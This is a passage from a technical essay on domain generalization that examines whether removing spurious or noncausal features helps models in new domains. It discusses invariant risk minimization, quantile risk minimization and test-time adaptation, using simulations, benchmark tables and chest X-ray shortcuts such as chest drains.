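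In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rose with a feature inside every domain, but a regression on the pooled data fit a negative slope. Invariant risk minimization and group DRO had a similar error. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions in new domains, and in another simulation each additional proxy lowered the error. Both simulations included the hidden variable by design, so they show only that the mechanism can work.

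Their evidence that it occurs in real data is weaker. For eight TableShift tasks, they estimated how much information the domain gives about the label once the features are known. Seven of the estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. But all the labels are binary, and no variable can give more than 1 bit (0.69 nats) of information about a binary label, so these estimates must be too high. Even accurate estimates could not establish hidden confounding, because the relation between the features and the label would also change if states simply had different eligibility rules.

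Their accuracy results also qualify the case for noncausal features. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy for Nastl and Hardt's groups of features, over the same eight tasks.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
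| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes differences in risk between domains) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained come from moving to the arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes. For three of the other methods, adding the remaining features slightly lowers accuracy. Much of the apparent benefit of ignoring causality could therefore come from using a less restrictive list of causes. The experiments with anti-causal features are better evidence that noncausal features help, because those features are very unlikely to be misclassified causes.

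### Were the test domains too mild?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the noncausal features' relation to the label stayed largely the same in the test domains. They looked at the three tasks (predicting income, public health insurance and voting) where causal features had done worst relative to the full feature set. Nastl and Hardt's measurements showed that many noncausal features' relation to the label barely changed between domains, while that of several supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task, changed a great deal. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the classification of features as causal is wrong or hidden variables interfere. Reddy and colleagues propose the second explanation.

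They then simulated a stronger shift. The label is

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise of variance 1}$$

where $x$ stands for the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ for the noncausal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s = 1$ in testing as well, a regression on all the features did better. With $s = -1$, the regression on $x$ alone did better.

A short calculation shows where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero, training data are plentiful, and $B$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$. The squared errors in testing are then

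$$1 + (1-s)^2B \;\text{ with all features} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + s^2B \;\text{ with } x \text{ alone}$$

Using all the features remains the better choice until $s$ falls below 1/2, so dropping the noncausal link helps only after it has lost more than half its strength. The equation treats $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ alike, so the simulation shows what a reversal does to any feature, causal or not.

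The TableShift results partly support the objection that the shifts are mild. On 11 of the 14 tasks that Nastl and Hardt took from the benchmark, a well-tuned baseline loses between 1 and 6.3 percentage points of accuracy in the test domain. On the other three it loses 11, 14 and 34 points, and using all the features still worked at least as well as using only the causal ones. But accuracy can fall sharply without any feature's correlation with the label reversing. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found that in-distribution accuracy and the change in label frequencies together account for 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. There is therefore little sign of the reversals that would favor causal features. Salaudeen and colleagues found the same weakness in image benchmarks.

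Nastl and Hardt largely accept this limit. In their own simulations, causal features perform better only after a strong shift, and they say their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, not on the theory itself. They ask its proponents for real datasets where causal methods succeed. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which shifts to expect. The 16 tasks are good evidence for keeping noncausal features if a developer's future domains will differ as these regions and patient groups do, but poor evidence if the developer expects a change like the retailer's promotion.

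### Removing a feature when data are scarce

Dropping a feature can lower accuracy even if the remaining features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a spurious one, $s$:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the result is $2z_1$, which gives $z_2$ no weight because $z_2$ is 0 in the training example. With $s$, training splits the weight equally between $z_1$ and $s$, giving $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so the predictor that uses $s$ is more accurate whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4.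 Outside that range, removing $s$ helps or makes no difference.

They found a similar effect in real photographs. They trained networks on 1,000 labeled faces from CelebA to detect lipstick, with and without a feature that records whether the person wears earrings.

| Group | Share of faces | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
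| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All faces | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowers accuracy by one point if the target set contains only the whole population, but raises worst-case accuracy by almost 26 points if the set contains every mixture of the four groups.

Khani and Liang also found that removing hair color from a network that used both hair color and earrings made it rely more on earrings, and its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A developer who removes every feature that might fail in some imaginable domain may therefore increase the damage from one they overlooked.

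More data can reduce the accuracy lost by removing a feature. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. Unlabeled data also helped. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more faces, then trained a network without the feature on those labels. It reached 83.2% overall and 58.7% on the earrings-only group, so it kept most of the benefit of removal while losing 0.3 points of overall accuracy.

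### Fine-tuning against many misleading cues

Large vision-language models raise the same issue on a bigger scale, because nobody can list all the cues they use. Yang and colleagues collected 124 kinds of misleading cue and fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, on some of them. They then tested the models on real images with other kinds of misleading cue and on ordinary images.

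| Fine-tuning images | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Real, misleading | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated, misleading | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading plus ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on generated images with misleading cues roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models had not trained on, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Such shortcuts can help because a cue that misleads in selected images can still be informative in most others.

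The generated images may account for part of the loss. The comparison includes no model fine-tuned on generated images without misleading cues, so it can't separate the effect of the cues from the effect of using generated images. Qwen lost nothing on ordinary images after fine-tuning on real images with misleading cues, though it also gained much less. The trade-off may therefore be smaller with better training data.

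### A small loss everywhere or a large loss somewhere

Suppose that a feature raises accuracy by $g$ points in ordinary domains and lowers it by $h$ points in harmful ones, and that a fraction $\rho$ of future cases comes from harmful domains. Leaving the feature out improves average accuracy if $\rho h > (1-\rho)g$, or

$$\rho > \frac{g}{g+h}$$

For color, with $p = 0.9$ in ordinary domains and 0.1 in harmful ones, $g$ is 15 and $h$ is 65, so the threshold is 19%. The same formula applies to fine-tuning on generated misleading images, which improves average accuracy only if misleading questions make up more than about 24% of the total for Qwen, or 30% for Llama. Yang and colleagues found their 124 cases among 55,911 benchmark questions. Their search covered only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so it missed some cases, but the true share is probably far below either threshold.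 This fine-tuning would therefore probably lower the average accuracy of an assistant that answers everyday questions.

Average accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. A diagnostic feature might raise accuracy by 2 points at each of 49 hospitals and lower it by 40 points at a fiftieth, with 1,000 patients at each. Removing the feature would cause 980 extra errors across the 49 hospitals and prevent 400 at the other one. If all errors are equally serious, the developer should keep the feature. But if the fiftieth hospital has no specialist to catch mistakes, so that each error there does five times the harm, those 400 errors count as 2,000, and the developer should remove the feature.

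The worst-case criterion does not use $\rho$. If the fiftieth hospital is in the target set, its result can determine the choice of predictor, however few patients it treats. A developer who uses this criterion therefore has to judge, when choosing the set, whether each domain is likely enough to matter. Duan and colleagues compare the accuracy given up in normal conditions to an insurance premium, and this loss can outweigh the value of the protection.

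The balance also depends on how quickly the developer would notice a failure. The retailer needed a year to learn whether a customer had left, so a reversed feature could have misdirected its offers for months before anyone could detect it. A delivery company that predicts arrival times learns the outcome the same day and can switch to another model within a week, so it can reasonably leave rare disruptions out of its target set and keep the features that work on ordinary days.

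## Can data choose the set?

A developer who has to decide which future domains matter might hope that the training data will settle the question. There is a short argument against this hope:

1. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the target set.
2. The target set contains distributions that the model will meet only after training, so the developer has no data from them.
3. The same training data are compatible with many different target sets.
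4. Something other than the training data therefore has to choose between those sets.

The earlier examples established the first premise. The second premise holds except for a model that will only ever run in its training domains, but restricting a model to those domains is also a choice of target set. The argument depends mostly on the third premise.

### One dataset, two chains of clinics

Suppose two chains of clinics, Northern and Southern, buy the same program for picking out urgent patients. The training data come from clinics outside both chains, where half the patients are urgent. The program can use two features, a symptom checklist and the color of the patient's folder. The checklist is right 75% of the time. Color matches the label 90% of the time, because nurses at the training clinics use red for urgent cases and green for routine ones. Northern's nurses follow the same custom.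 Southern's nurses reverse the colors, so color matches the label only 10% of the time. These are the numbers from the shape-and-color example, with the checklist in place of shape.

A predictor that follows folder color is right for 90% of Northern's patients and 10% of Southern's. A training method that sees only the shared data has to give both chains the same predictor. Accuracy is linear in the match rate $p$, so a predictor's average accuracy over the two chains equals its accuracy at $p = 0.5$, where color carries no information and no predictor exceeds 75%. With separate predictors, each chain could reach 90%, Southern by reversing the color rule. More patients from the training clinics would not help, because the 75% limit on the average applies even to a developer who knows the training distribution exactly.

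Data can still suggest that a set might be too narrow. If one training clinic had used red for routine cases, the developer would know that such clinics exist and would have reason to doubt a set with $p$ always above 0.8. But no amount of training data can show that a set is wide enough, because a clinic that nobody has visited may fall outside it. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to the possible sets and update them, but here the training data are equally likely whichever chain comes next, so the answer would come entirely from the prior.

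Researchers in the field mostly accept the conclusion. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, write that nobody should expect an algorithm to recognize a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) suggests asking which strong assumptions are most useful in a given setting. Three groups of methods are nevertheless designed to work without a full description of the target set.

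### Keeping whatever is invariant

If the training data come from several domains, a developer can look for relations that are the same in all of them and rely on those. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the features, the procedure tests whether a single regression fits all the domains with the same coefficients and error distribution. It then selects only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

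One example uses gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in the observational data, so the empty subset failed the test. When the regression included a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

The procedure is guaranteed to rarely select a feature that isn't a cause of the label, under two conditions. The domains must differ only through interventions on variables other than the label, and no hidden variable can affect both the features and the label. The label's direct causes then form an invariant subset, which passes the test with high probability. To keep this guarantee, the procedure selects fewer features when the domains are uninformative. If the domains are identical and the data jointly Gaussian, every subset is invariant, including the empty one, and the procedure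 selects nothing. It also selected nothing when Zuo and Wang applied it to bicycle rentals, where its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares on all the weather features.

Testing subsets makes little sense for pixels, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns its own features. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training domain $e$:

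$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

This problem is hard to solve directly. In practice they fix $w$ at the number 1 and replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not lower the loss in any training domain. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

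In their cause-and-effect example, the best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 in both training domains. The best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.976 where $\sigma^2 = 20$. IRM therefore discards $X_2$ on the strength of a difference of 0.024. (A predictor that ignores both features is also invariant, but it has a higher risk.)

So IRM still assumes a target set. In effect, it assumes that any relation that varied during training could vary without limit, and that any relation that did not vary is permanent. Either assumption can be wrong. With training domains at $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, IRM should drop color. This is right if $p$ may fall to 0.1, but it discards useful information if $p$ stays above 0.8. If both training domains had $p = 0.9$, IRM would keep color, even if $p$ later fell.

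As in the cause-and-effect example, Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly assume a target set in which the features can change in any way, but the average label for given direct causes stays fixed and the noise around it stays bounded. This assumption allows IRM to extrapolate. Minimizing the worst risk over the two training domains gives a predictor suited to $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, while the IRM predictor suits every value of $\sigma^2$.

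The method can work when the assumption holds. In a comparison by Eastwood and colleagues, IRM reached 69.7% accuracy in the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, against 27.9% for ERM and 72.1% for a network given only grayscale digits. But IRM reached 69.7% only when it started from a network that had already had some ordinary training. From a random start, it reached 52.5%.

### How many domains invariance needs

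For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to their whole set if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ the number that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 kept, this means more than 100 domains. The domains must also differ in enough directions. Two random halves of one dataset add nothing, and splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the developer hopes to find. In their experiments two domains were often sufficient, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

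In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a simpler model, where the label shifts the average of every feature and the shift in the unstable features depends on the domain. They found that linear IRM finds the predictor that uses only stable features if there are more training domains than unstable dimensions, and otherwise relies on unstable features.

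A small example shows how this happens. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. Two unstable features have independent noise of variance 1, and their averages are:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| Training domain 2 | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| New domain | $-y$ | $-2y$ | $-3y$ |

Neither feature is invariant, but their sum is invariant across the two training domains. The sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in both, so IRM would keep it, but it is correct only 2% of the time in the new domain. Adding a third training domain where both features average $2y$ would show that the sum is not invariant, and no other combination of the two features would be invariant across all three. Real images, however, have far more unstable dimensions than there are training domains available.

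For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training data. In a domain sufficiently unlike the training domains, it behaves like ERM on almost every input, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable relations are reversed there. This can happen because the penalty constrains the predictor only where training inputs occur. IRM therefore needs training domains that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case little extrapolation is required.

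Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, gave an algorithm that needs far fewer domains, with the number growing only logarithmically in the number of unstable dimensions. The algorithm divides the training domains into groups. In each round it takes a new group and keeps only the directions whose covariance, for a given label, matches across the domains in that group. An unstable direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The proof assumes that the unstable features' covariances contain an independent random component in every domain, so the method needs fewer domains because it makes a substantive assumption about how they arise.

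Even with more training domains, some assumptions about the unseen ones would remain. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training domains together cover all values of the label's causes, and cites a proof that, without this coverage, generalization can be impossible even in a simple linear problem. For example, if no training hospital treats children, a pattern that holds for adults at every hospital doesn't show how a disease looks in a child.

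The developer can also exercise judgment earlier, when defining the domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, builds training domains that differ in the strength of their spurious correlations, because IRM cannot detect a correlation that stays constant across domains. This is a sensible way to test the method, but whoever builds the domains must already know which correlations to vary.

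With enough varied training domains, developers can use invariance without naming the unstable features in advance. They still have to assume that the relations that held throughout training will continue to hold, and that the others may change enough to justify dropping them. The first assumption is sometimes easy to defend. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* mentions a study of birth rates in different countries, where invariance is reasonable if the continent affects birth rates only through recorded variables such as income and education. Judging whether the recorded variables are sufficient requires knowledge of birth rates.

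### Treating domains as random draws

Garg and colleagues give up on guarantees for every domain and instead assume that training and future domains are drawn independently from a single distribution over domains. A developer might draw several US states at random, collect pictures of road signs in each, and use the model in another randomly drawn state. One random picture from each training state then gives a random sample of the pictures the model will be used on, so the standard guarantees of ordinary learning apply. More pictures per state can help, but the number of states limits what the developer can learn about differences between states.

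Garg and colleagues' guarantees concern average error. Eastwood and colleagues use the same assumption to control the bad cases too. Let $\pi$ be the distribution over domains. Their quantile risk minimization solves

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\pi}\big\{R_e(f)\le t\big\}\ge\alpha$$

For each predictor, let $t$ be the lowest risk level that it does not exceed in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains. The solution is the predictor with the smallest $t$. This $t$ is the median risk when $\alpha = 0.5$ and the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with probability zero, when $\alpha = 1$.

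Suppose that 95% of clinics use red for urgent cases, with $p = 0.9$, and 5% use it for routine ones, with $p = 0.1$. Following the folder gives an error rate of 10% in the first group and 90% in the second, while following the checklist gives 25% everywhere. The best predictor follows the folder for any $\alpha$ up to 0.95 and the checklist above that. A developer could learn the 95% and 5% shares from data, but would have to choose on other grounds whether to plan for 90% of clinics or 99%.

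There is still a target set inside this method. The same objective can be written as

$$\min_f\;\min_{S:\,\pi(S)\ge\alpha}\;\max_{e\in S}\,R_e(f)$$

where $S$ is a set of domains. The developer fixes the probability of the set, and the optimization chooses its members, leaving out the domains where the predictor does worst. How badly it does there has no effect on the objective, so an error rate of 90% in the omitted clinics counts the same as one of 30%.

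In practice, the developer has only the risks in the training domains and must estimate the rest of the distribution from them. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed risks so that the estimated distribution extends beyond the largest one. If the smoothed distribution is Gaussian, their method minimizes the average risk plus a multiple of the risks' standard deviation, and the multiple grows with $\alpha$. With training domains at $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, following color has error rates of 10% and 20%, with an average of 15% and a sample standard deviation of 7.1 points. Following shape has a constant error rate of 25%, so the method switches to shape when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.92. A heavier tail would move this threshold, and the two observed error rates give no reason to prefer a Gaussian tail. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method puts more weight on equal risks across domains,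 and under certain conditions it recovers the causal predictor.

The estimate is based on more evidence when there are many domains. One test used animal pictures from 243 camera traps for training and pictures from 48 others for testing. The table gives the loss across the test cameras.

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
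| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk minimization, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk minimization, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

If the test cameras were random draws from the same source as the training cameras, ERM should have had the best average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to judge, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones. The second explanation would mean that the method's central assumption was false in the benchmark used to test it, though the method still did well.

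They concede that independent draws are rare in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data, and deploying to all US hospitals, where the model should succeed with probability about $\alpha$. They argue that assumptions about the type of shift are hard to justify and impossible to test, whereas a developer can draw a random sample.

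This argument is strong where sampling is possible, but a sample can miss rare domains. A random sample of 100 hospitals has a 37% chance of missing a kind of hospital that makes up 1% of the total. More seriously, nobody can sample next year's hospitals, just as the retailer could not sample the customers who would come after its promotion. With quantile risk minimization, the developer doesn't have to describe how domains differ, but must still choose which population of domains to sample and how large $\alpha$ should be, and must assume that the source of domains stays the same.

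### Using the new domain's inputs

A developer cannot tell Northern from Southern using the training data, but can do so using unlabeled records from each chain. If the checklist is right 75% of the time in both chains, the folder color and the checklist agree for 70% of Northern's patients and only 30% of Southern's. The agreement rate is $0.25 + 0.5p$, so a developer who observes 30% can solve for $p = 0.1$ and reverse how the predictor uses the colors. The earlier 75% limit no longer applies, because the developer can now give the two chains different predictors.

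*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into a method called stable feature boosting. The training domains supply a stable predictor, which the developer can learn with IRM or a similar method. In the new domain, that predictor assigns provisional labels $\hat Y$, and a second classifier learns to predict them from the unstable features $X_U$. The provisional labels contain mistakes, so the method corrects for them. If they are right for a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of the true 0s and $\epsilon_1$ of the true 1s, then

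$$\Pr(Y=1\mid X_U)=\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid X_U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

At Southern, the checklist marks 30% of patients with red folders as urgent. The formula gives $(0.30+0.75-1)/0.5 = 0.1$, which is the correct share of these patients who are urgent. The method then combines the stable and unstable evidence by adding log-odds, as in the shape-and-color example.

The formula requires that the stable features have the same relation to the label as in training, carry some information about it in the new domain, and be independent of the unstable features once the label is known. Under these conditions, the formula works even with a stable predictor barely better than chance, if there is enough unlabeled data.

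In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for its stable part alone and 89.9% for a network trained on labeled data from that domain. The gains on real images were smaller. On the PACS sketches, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%. On a dataset of tissue slides, all the methods performed about equally when properly tuned.

Whether a feature is stable depends on the target set. In a hypothetical third chain, Eastern, red means urgent and $p = 0.9$, but a new version of the checklist has its yes and no boxes swapped, so it is right only 25% of the time. Color and checklist agree for 30% of Eastern's patients, as at Southern. Stable feature boosting would again reverse the colors and be right for 10% of the patients. The two chains' unlabeled records are identical because Eastern is Southern with every label swapped. Choosing which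 feature to trust therefore requires knowing about the new form or the nurses' custom.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, keep a different part of the distribution fixed. In test-time label-shift adaptation, the developer names a nuisance attribute $z$, such as a patient's sex, and has it labeled in the training data. The frequency of each combination of label and attribute may change, but inputs with a given combination must look the same everywhere. The method trains a classifier to predict the combination and then adjusts its probabilities for the new domain:

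$$P_{\text{new}}(y,z\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,z\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,z)}\;P_{\text{new}}(y,z)$$

The new frequencies are unknown, so the method estimates them. It starts with the training frequencies, computes each new input's probability of belonging to each combination, averages these probabilities to update the frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies converge.

Sun and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, predicting fluid around the lungs with sex as the attribute. They trained on data where the two were strongly correlated and tested on 21 distributions that ranged from that correlation to its opposite. ERM got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed, while methods that ignored sex performed about equally throughout. The adapted classifier did better than those methods when sex was informative in either direction, and about the same when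 it wasn't. Adaptation doesn't always improve accuracy. It raised average accuracy on the Waterbirds benchmark from 93.2% to 95.2%, but on a collection of online comments, where the most common combination of label and attribute had become even more common, it reached 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ERM.

This set is close to the nuisance-varying family described earlier, except that label frequencies may change too. The developer still has to choose the family, including the attribute, but no longer has to specify how much the link between label and attribute might change. If a new scanner changes how the disease looks, the family is wrong, and the method could mistake the change for a difference in frequencies. Sun and colleagues note that the assumption becomes more plausible as $z$ includes more factors, but estimation also becomes harder.

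### Two shifts that leave the same trace

Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, uses unlabeled inputs to choose the features for each new domain. The developer fits one predictor for each subset of the features on the pooled training data. For every training domain, the developer records each predictor's error and a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. The method uses these records to learn a rule that maps summaries to subsets. In a new domain, it computes the summary from a batch of unlabeled inputs and applies the rule.

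This works well in the proxy model, where $X$ stands in for an unrecorded cause $C_1$ and the developer also records another cause, $C_2$. Added noise makes $X$ less reliable, but it also raises the variance of $X$. For the predictor with the ordinary training weight, and with no change in the average of $C_1$, dropping $X$ improves prediction when its variance exceeds that of $C_2$ by more than 4. The developer can measure both variances without labels.

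On real data the advantage was modest. For the bicycle rentals, covariate selection had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares and 30.4 for a more flexible method that adjusted every weight to the day's summary. When predicting income in US states, the two adaptive methods were nearly tied and only slightly better than least squares, as long as they learned their own summaries. With a fixed summary, the flexible method had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose inputs were far outside the range of the training states. Covariate selection had an error of 0.89 there, because choosing among fixed predictors limits the error in an unfamiliar domain.

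The rule can learn when to drop the proxy only if the proxy fails in some training domains. The method's error bound also requires training and new domains to be independent draws from one source, as quantile risk minimization does. Zuo and Wang show that some choices cannot be made from inputs alone, even with unlimited domains and inputs.

Suppose that noise of variance 4 enters the proxy model, either in the hidden cause $C_1$ or directly in $X$. Both changes raise the variance of $X$ from 3 to 7 and leave its covariance with $C_2$ as it was. Because the variables are Gaussian, the two input distributions are identical. The errors are not:

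| Where the noise enters | Variance of $X$ | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ | Error using $C_2$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause $C_1$ | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Proxy $X$ | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |

The developer should keep $X$ if the hidden cause has become more variable, because there is then more to learn from its proxy, but drop $X$ if the proxy itself has become noisier. No summary of the inputs, however detailed, can distinguish the two cases. A developer who knew which case applied could reduce the error to 1.83 in either one by adjusting the weight on $X$ instead of only keeping or dropping it. Without that knowledge, no predictor can guarantee an error below 2.5. Shifts in the averages of $C_1$ and $X$ create the same ambiguity.

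If $X$ is a laboratory measurement, the unlabeled data show only that its readings have become more spread out. The hospital may have begun to admit a wider range of patients, or the laboratory may have bought a cheaper instrument. Zuo and Wang conclude that the developer needs information beyond the inputs, such as knowledge of which changes can occur. A laboratory technician could probably tell the developer quickly which change happened. Labels for a few dozen patients would usually be enough too, since the error of the predictor that uses $C_2$ alone is three times as large in one case as in the other. But those labels arrive after deployment, and for a model that predicts five-year survival, they would take five years.

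## How specialists can specify the set: chest X-rays as a worked case

A laboratory technician can tell whether readings have spread out because of a new instrument or because of new patients. Choosing a target set requires facts like this, as well as forecasts and value judgments, and each of the three comes from different people.

The facts are about what can change. A radiographer, who takes the X-rays, knows which scanner produces grainy pictures and how staff label them. A ward nurse knows when patients receive treatment, and an epidemiologist knows how the mix of patients varies with the season. Forecasting where the model will run requires information that medical training doesn't provide. The vendor knows which hospitals have signed contracts, and a purchasing department knows which scanner is due for replacement.

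Which failures matter most is a value judgment, and clinicians, patients and the hospital that answers for mistakes all have a claim to make it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians told a coding agent in ordinary language what model they wanted, and the agent built it. One clinician wanted a second reader that would check for small collapsed lungs and rarely interrupt. The agent set a strict threshold, which cut false alerts at an outside hospital from 2.59% to 0.71% of normal lung tops. Another request was for a skin-cancer classifier that would miss as few melanomas as possible. No dataset could have shown which user should worry more about false alarms and which about missed cases.

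### Four cues in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays contain many traces of how, where and when they were taken. For each of four such traces, whether a model can safely use it depends largely on one fact about clinical practice.

| Cue | Harmless target set | Dangerous target set | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | An archive in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain | New emergency patients mixed with recovering patients who still have drains | Whether the X-ray comes before or after treatment |
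| Metal token marking left or right | The same hospitals, with the same tokens and patient mix | A new hospital with a familiar token and far fewer sick patients | Whether the style of token goes with how ill the patients are |
| Scanner trace | One hospital with a fixed rule for who goes to which scanner | The same hospital after it swaps scanners between departments | How staff assign patients to scanners |
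| Source of the image in a COVID-19 dataset | More images from the same collections | Adults with and without COVID-19 at one hospital | Which patients the hospital would test |

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays, so a network can score well by detecting the tube. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. That study's network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without, which come from the patients who may still need a diagnosis. When Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and reports, the gap was much smaller, with 0.840 on images with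 drains and 0.812 on images without.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured the dependence more directly. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.995 when distinguishing pneumothorax patients with drains from other patients without them. For pneumothorax patients without drains and other patients with them, the AUROC was 0.226, so the network usually ranked the patient who had only a drain higher. They see no reason why large pretrained models would avoid this, since a classifier trained on top of such a model will still use a drain if it is visible and predictive.

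Their explanation is that the network learns a separate disease rate for patients with and without drains. Let $\pi_g$ be the rate in group $g$ during training and $\pi^*$ a common reference rate. To remove the difference, one can adjust each patient's odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

If half the training patients have a pneumothorax, the pneumothorax rate is 25% among patients without a drain and 75% among those with one. Adjusting to a reference rate of 50% raises a score of 25% for a patient without a drain to 50%. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a correction for each group on validation data, after which the AUROC was 0.73 in both comparisons. Their test set had only 100 images, so both values are rough.

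The correction helps in some hospitals and hurts in others. Let $a$ be the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain and $b$ the share of other patients with one. The correction leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so it matters only when one patient has a drain and the other doesn't. If images of each combination of disease and drain look the same everywhere, the uncorrected network's advantage in overall AUROC is

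$$0.265\,a(1-b) \;-\; 0.504\,(1-a)\,b$$

This is positive when the odds ratio $\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)b}$ exceeds about 1.9, and in the training data the ratio is 9. A radiologist who expects drains to remain that informative has reason to keep using them, while one who expects the ratio to fall below 1.9 somewhere has reason to apply the correction.

If nobody in the emergency room has a drain yet, both versions of the network rank the patients in the same order. The uncorrected version can still miss cases, because it has learned that patients without drains are rarely ill and may score them all below the alarm threshold.

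### Tokens, scanners and data sources

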